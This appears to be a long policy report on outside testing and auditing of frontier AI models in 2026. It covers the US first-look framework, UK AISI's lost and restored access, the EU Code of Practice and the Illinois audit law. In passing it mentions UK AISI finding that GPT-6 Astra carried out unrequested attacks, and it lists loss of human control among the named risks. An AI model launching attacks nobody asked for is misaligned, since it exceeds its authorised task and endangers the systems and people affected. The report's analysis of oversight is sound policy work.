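People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework did not clearly define "state of the art". Within a day, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open models. Under the leaked definition, a developer could avoid the first look by publishing its model's weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

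The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Daily Signal reports two defences of the secrecy, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, which developers could otherwise train their models on, but not the rest. The order makes the benchmarking process classified but not the framework, which covers matters such as how a company applies and who chooses the partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same distinction between the tests and how the programme works. Although the document was still changing, the White House could have published dated versions of it.

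Secrecy may also weaken the programme itself. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, quotes two critics with quite different politics. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", while Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to do this work where people can question it.

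In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed to a further weakness: the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors while the agencies keep the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings and take no money from the developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

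### London loses access

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

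Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and said when announcing the model that only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic did not submit to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Neither company gave a public explanation.

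The loss mattered most for Mythos 5.1, because UK AISI cannot test a model restricted to American organisations. It can test a model on general sale as any customer could, but without a helpful-only version and too late to help repair the safeguards. METR assessed Opus 5.5 that month, so for a time a private group in the United States apparently had better access than the British government.

The official's claim about a settled policy is hard to check. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that summer, which would fit the policy only if US agencies had tested it first. The request also appears to go further than Sacks's reading of the order, since he thought models with version numbers like Opus 5.5's would be exempt. Although it was formally a request, Anthropic had reason to treat it as more than that, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk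 in March, and earlier in the year the government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied it. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic for *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the developers whose unreleased models the institute could test again.

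Narayan confirmed the change in a speech the next day. When asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models.

Later events partly support him. By 25 November AISI had announced no new test of an unreleased model since the reversal. But in December it published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version. This is good evidence that the institute is getting OpenAI's models before release again. There seems to be no similar evidence for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and it is not known whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Neither government has published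 terms, so US agencies may still get access first.

### The US centre falls silent

While Britain was recovering its access, the American centre, CAISI, was publishing less. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. CAISI still published at least one report during the pause, a joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the other reports had stopped.

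The centre then got its third name, changing from CAISI to CAISSI. Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence" in September, and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. NIST now uses "super intelligence" for its AI work in general, so the centre's new name probably reflects the president's vocabulary rather than a change in its work.

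A change in who directs the centre would matter more. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, with the head of NIST filling in. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials also told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously and AP does not name the office, so their account is less certain than the vacancy. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

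Critics fear that political staff could alter or soften findings to suit the technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and add to its budget, which is only about an eighth of UK AISI's. But without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether the centre was using its influence to get dangerous models fixed or to play down the danger.

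The NSA has far greater resources, but its new role covers only cyber attacks. Civilian testing for biological weapons and other national security risks still falls largely to a small centre with an acting head. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked AP what government testing is for if the largest companies are also to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that the centre can bring in people with security clearances and doesn't depend on developers for business. But because the centre stays silent, the public can make little use of that independence.

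### One first look or several testers

The best argument for a national first look is the head start it gives defenders. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the agencies can look for those flaws first and get them repaired. Executive Order 14409 sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. Only a national agency can use certain secrets. Each extra tester is also another place from which a model without safeguards might leak. UK AISI's own accident in July is a fair reason for caution.

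These points justify keeping a dangerous model from the public for a few weeks, but they are much weaker reasons to keep it from a close ally's testers. British and American hospitals use much of the same software, so both countries benefit when UK AISI finds a flaw and the maker repairs it. Tests for American developers had also reached real victims that year, which is a reason for better containment everywhere.

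Timing is the practical problem. Suppose a developer plans to give a finished model to trusted partners after 30 days and to the public two weeks later. If US agencies use all 30 days and UK AISI can start only afterwards, UK AISI has two weeks before the public release, which is enough for its automated tests and a report but not for its most thorough work. If the partners and the public get the model on the same day, it has no time to test before release. If both governments start together, each has at least 30 days and the release is not delayed.

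A second tester can also catch what the first one misses. If two institutes each had an independent 70% chance of noticing some dangerous behaviour, at least one would notice it 91% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice, because institutes with the same access and similar methods tend to miss the same things. They gain more from a second test when they work differently, as the British and American institutes did in their joint tests of 2024.

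Having several testers also makes it harder for one government to withhold an awkward result. UK AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks four days after Politico's story, when the American centre was publishing almost nothing. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, so it may have a reason to keep some of the flaws a model finds for its own use. Governments can also favour some companies over others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the power to help choose trusted partners could be used against firms in conflict with the administration.

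A short American head start is defensible for models that are substantially better at hacking than their predecessors. But making allies wait until the Americans have finished sacrifices a good deal of checking for little extra security, particularly when the American results stay secret. It would be better to let both start at once and send the most sensitive findings to Washington and the developer before anyone publishes them.

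### What the international network can do

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access. The September request showed that this agreement had little force without the White House's support. Institutes in smaller countries are in an even weaker position because they have less expertise to offer developers and their governments have less influence in Washington.

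The institutes also meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which gathered in Seoul in July 2026. Its published work covers best practice and open questions in testing. UK AISI has separate agreements with Australia, on evaluation methods and shared findings, and with Germany. Neither the network nor these agreements give members the right to see an unreleased model.

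Shared methods still help when only some countries' institutes have access to a model. If institutes agree on how to run an agent, how much computing power to allow and how to treat cheating, a country shut out of a test can at least interpret the result. An institute without access could also send its tests to one that has it and receive the scores. It would have to trust the other institute to keep the questions secret and run them properly, and the other institute's government would have to allow the scores to leave the country.

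Members can do the most with open-weight models, which no government can keep to itself once the weights are public. The best of these trail closed models in hacking skill by about half a year, so an institute that can test only open-weight models learns roughly what hacking the best closed models could do six months earlier. This helps it plan defences but comes too late to influence the closed models' release.

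LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to make a single set of global standards for advanced AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Such standards could include a guaranteed testing period for allied institutes. They would have little effect without American agreement, because most of the closed models the institutes want to see are American. But Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in the technology.

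## Laws that require an outside assessor

Nearly all outside assessments from 2024 to 2026 happened because the developer agreed to them. The European Union and Illinois are now making outside scrutiny mandatory. The EU wants specialists to test models for particular harms, while Illinois wants auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety rules.

### Outside testing under the EU's code of practice

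The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks specific to such models that could seriously affect the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

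Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires a signatory to have qualified independent assessors test the model for the risk in question, in addition to running its own tests. Assessors must have significant expertise in that risk, experience in testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. For testing teams in general, the Code's examples of suitable expertise include holding a doctorate, having designed a widely used test, or having worked in the field for three years. To be independent, an assessor must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control.

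The developer must give assessors adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code lists access to helpful-only versions of a model, its written reasoning and its internal activity, each "as appropriate". It gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks, so a shorter test does not automatically breach the Code. The developer may not store or analyse the assessor's questions and the model's answers without permission. UK AISI has had to ask for this guarantee case by case. The appendix gives assessors no right to publish. The developer publishes a summary of its own report where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

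There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that either was on the market before the chapter appeared or has been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and there must be no known difference that would increase the risk. This exception is sensible for a small, cheap model, but it relies on the developer's own knowledge. UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks by testing for them, and a developer that had not run such a test could truthfully report no known difference.

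The second exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified assessor. The developer must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can still release the model. Because there are so few specialists, a developer might use this exception fairly often. A developer that dislikes scrutiny also has little reason to offer assessors attractive terms.

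CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might shape expectations worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already compares the outside testing of eight developers, three of them Chinese, with the appendix.

### The Commission's own power to test

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reports that the first draft of the Code named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as a possible tester. The final appendix leaves it to the developer to appoint the assessor.

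Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a separate power to evaluate a model through the AI Office. The office can do so to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the developer's documents are not enough to establish this, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, and a related article lets it require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. UK AISI and the US centre have none of these powers.

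The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. It has also hired specialist contractors for different areas of risk, so it does not have to rely on assessors that the developer picked. It does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, and the article does not oblige it to examine a model before release.

Staffing may matter as much as legal authority. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. They cited UK AISI as a model because it recruits technical staff quickly and pays them unusually well for government, although it has no law to enforce.

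### Illinois, California and New York

Three American states have passed safety laws for the most advanced models, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

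The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, manages the risks of using its models internally, and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

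Every year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these requirements. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer's payment for the audit may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

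The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy on request, which will make it harder to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure.

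A bad audit does not stop a release. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report from Rewind 93.5, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $3 million per violation. That cap is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it does not cover child sexual abuse imagery. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. Deciding whether that exclusion applies would take the same specialist judgement as the biology tests.

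California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described commitment rather than an audit mandate. Such descriptions can commit a company to very little. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments quotes safety policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

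California legislators have also tried to create a supply of auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither proposal required developers to hire an auditor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord covers companies anywhere in the country, and they can act on it before 2028. But it is voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for choosing a lenient auditor or failing to appoint one. Illinois law, by contrast, prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor in which it holds shares.

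### The difference between a test and an audit

Some outside assessors test a model to find out whether it can cause a particular harm or tends to do so. Others audit a company to check whether its staff followed the company's own rules. Each kind of assessment can miss problems the other would find. For example, testing a finished model won't reveal that its developer stores the weights on a poorly protected server, and an audit of storage rules won't reveal that the model can explain how to grow a virus.

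*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
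|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; model outputs and reasoning, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
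| AAL-3, high | Years; full internals of every model, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

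Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's embedded team at Anthropic probably comes closer to AAL-2, since it has much deeper access and more time. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have some stake in the demand for audits.

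Illinois does not specify how thorough an audit must be. One auditor could spend three weeks on documents and another six months on interviews and logs, and both might report substantial compliance. Readers will have to judge from the report's methods section how much to rely on that finding.

### How a company could pass an audit and miss a danger

Suppose a developer called Larch has one rule about biological weapons. It asks every new model 200 questions about laboratory work, and if the model gets more than 60% right, Larch adds a filter before anyone uses it. Its latest model gets 52%, so Larch releases it without the filter. Two months later, engineers connect the model to a library of laboratory methods and to software for designing DNA. With these tools it would get 75%, but nobody repeats the test because the rule applies only to new models.

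An AAL-1 auditor reads the test report, speaks to the staff who signed it, tries the model without its new tools and finds no breach. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the test questions, gets much the same score and confirms that the right people approved the release. This rules out an invented score or a skipped test.

An AAL-3 auditor would see the engineers add the tools, but Larch still passes if the only question is whether it kept its rule. An AAL-4 auditor could correctly add that Larch has deceived nobody. A higher level makes the auditor surer of the answer, but it can't fix a badly chosen question.

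A biologist who tested the product as customers use it might find the problem in a day, as might an AAL-2 auditor who was free to criticise the rule and happened to examine the upgraded product. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of failure, in which a system changes after somebody has checked it, "configuration drift". They want audit conclusions to expire when the system changes significantly, with automatic monitoring to detect the change. A yearly audit is slow by comparison. Anthropic alone released at least three Opus models between February and September 2026.

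Unlike Larch's rule, many real ones contain no number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study scored written commitments, not conduct, so a company could behave better than its policy suggests. But an auditor cannot easily find that a company has broken a promise to "consider" pausing development.

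Legal penalties may encourage vague commitments. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a precise commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one. Illinois requires each framework to cover specified topics, which should help, but the developer still chooses its own thresholds. It can also weaken them later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

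### Cost, scarce auditors and box-ticking

The fee is a weak objection for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues stress that their estimates are very uncertain, but even a fee several times as high would be affordable. Staff time and release delays are probably a greater burden. A legal duty spreads that burden fairly, whereas under a voluntary scheme careful companies bear it and their competitors avoid it. The EU's duties depend on computing power rather than revenue, so they could reach much smaller firms. The Code lets those firms ask the AI Office for support.

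The shortage of assessors is harder to dismiss, though its size depends on how many models the rules cover. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 developers. If each released two major models a year and needed an outside test for each of the four named risks, they would need 40 to 120 tests a year. A team that spent 20 business days on each test could do about 12 a year, so 4 to 10 specialist teams could do the work, which seems achievable. But the drafters also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. Testing 200 models would require nearly 70 teams, unless most of the models qualified as similarly safe.

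Illinois's engrossed bill makes no exception for a developer that cannot find an auditor, but it eases the problem by accepting firms that contract with AI safety experts. A general audit firm could qualify by hiring two or three specialists. This would quickly increase the supply of auditors, but the people who understand the models might have little say in the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors. They also want a public body to inspect the auditors' work, as one does in the United States for firms that audit company accounts.

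Financial auditing also shows how outside assessment can turn into box-ticking. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors failed to prevent, and the public still tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. A signed report on an AI company could create the same false confidence, especially if newspapers shorten "substantially complied with its own framework" to "safe". As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures, follow up whatever worries them and state plainly what they did not check.

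Some simple checks are still useful. For example, an auditor with no knowledge of hacking could confirm that a developer's cyber tests ran without internet access, a precaution missing from Irregular's tests.
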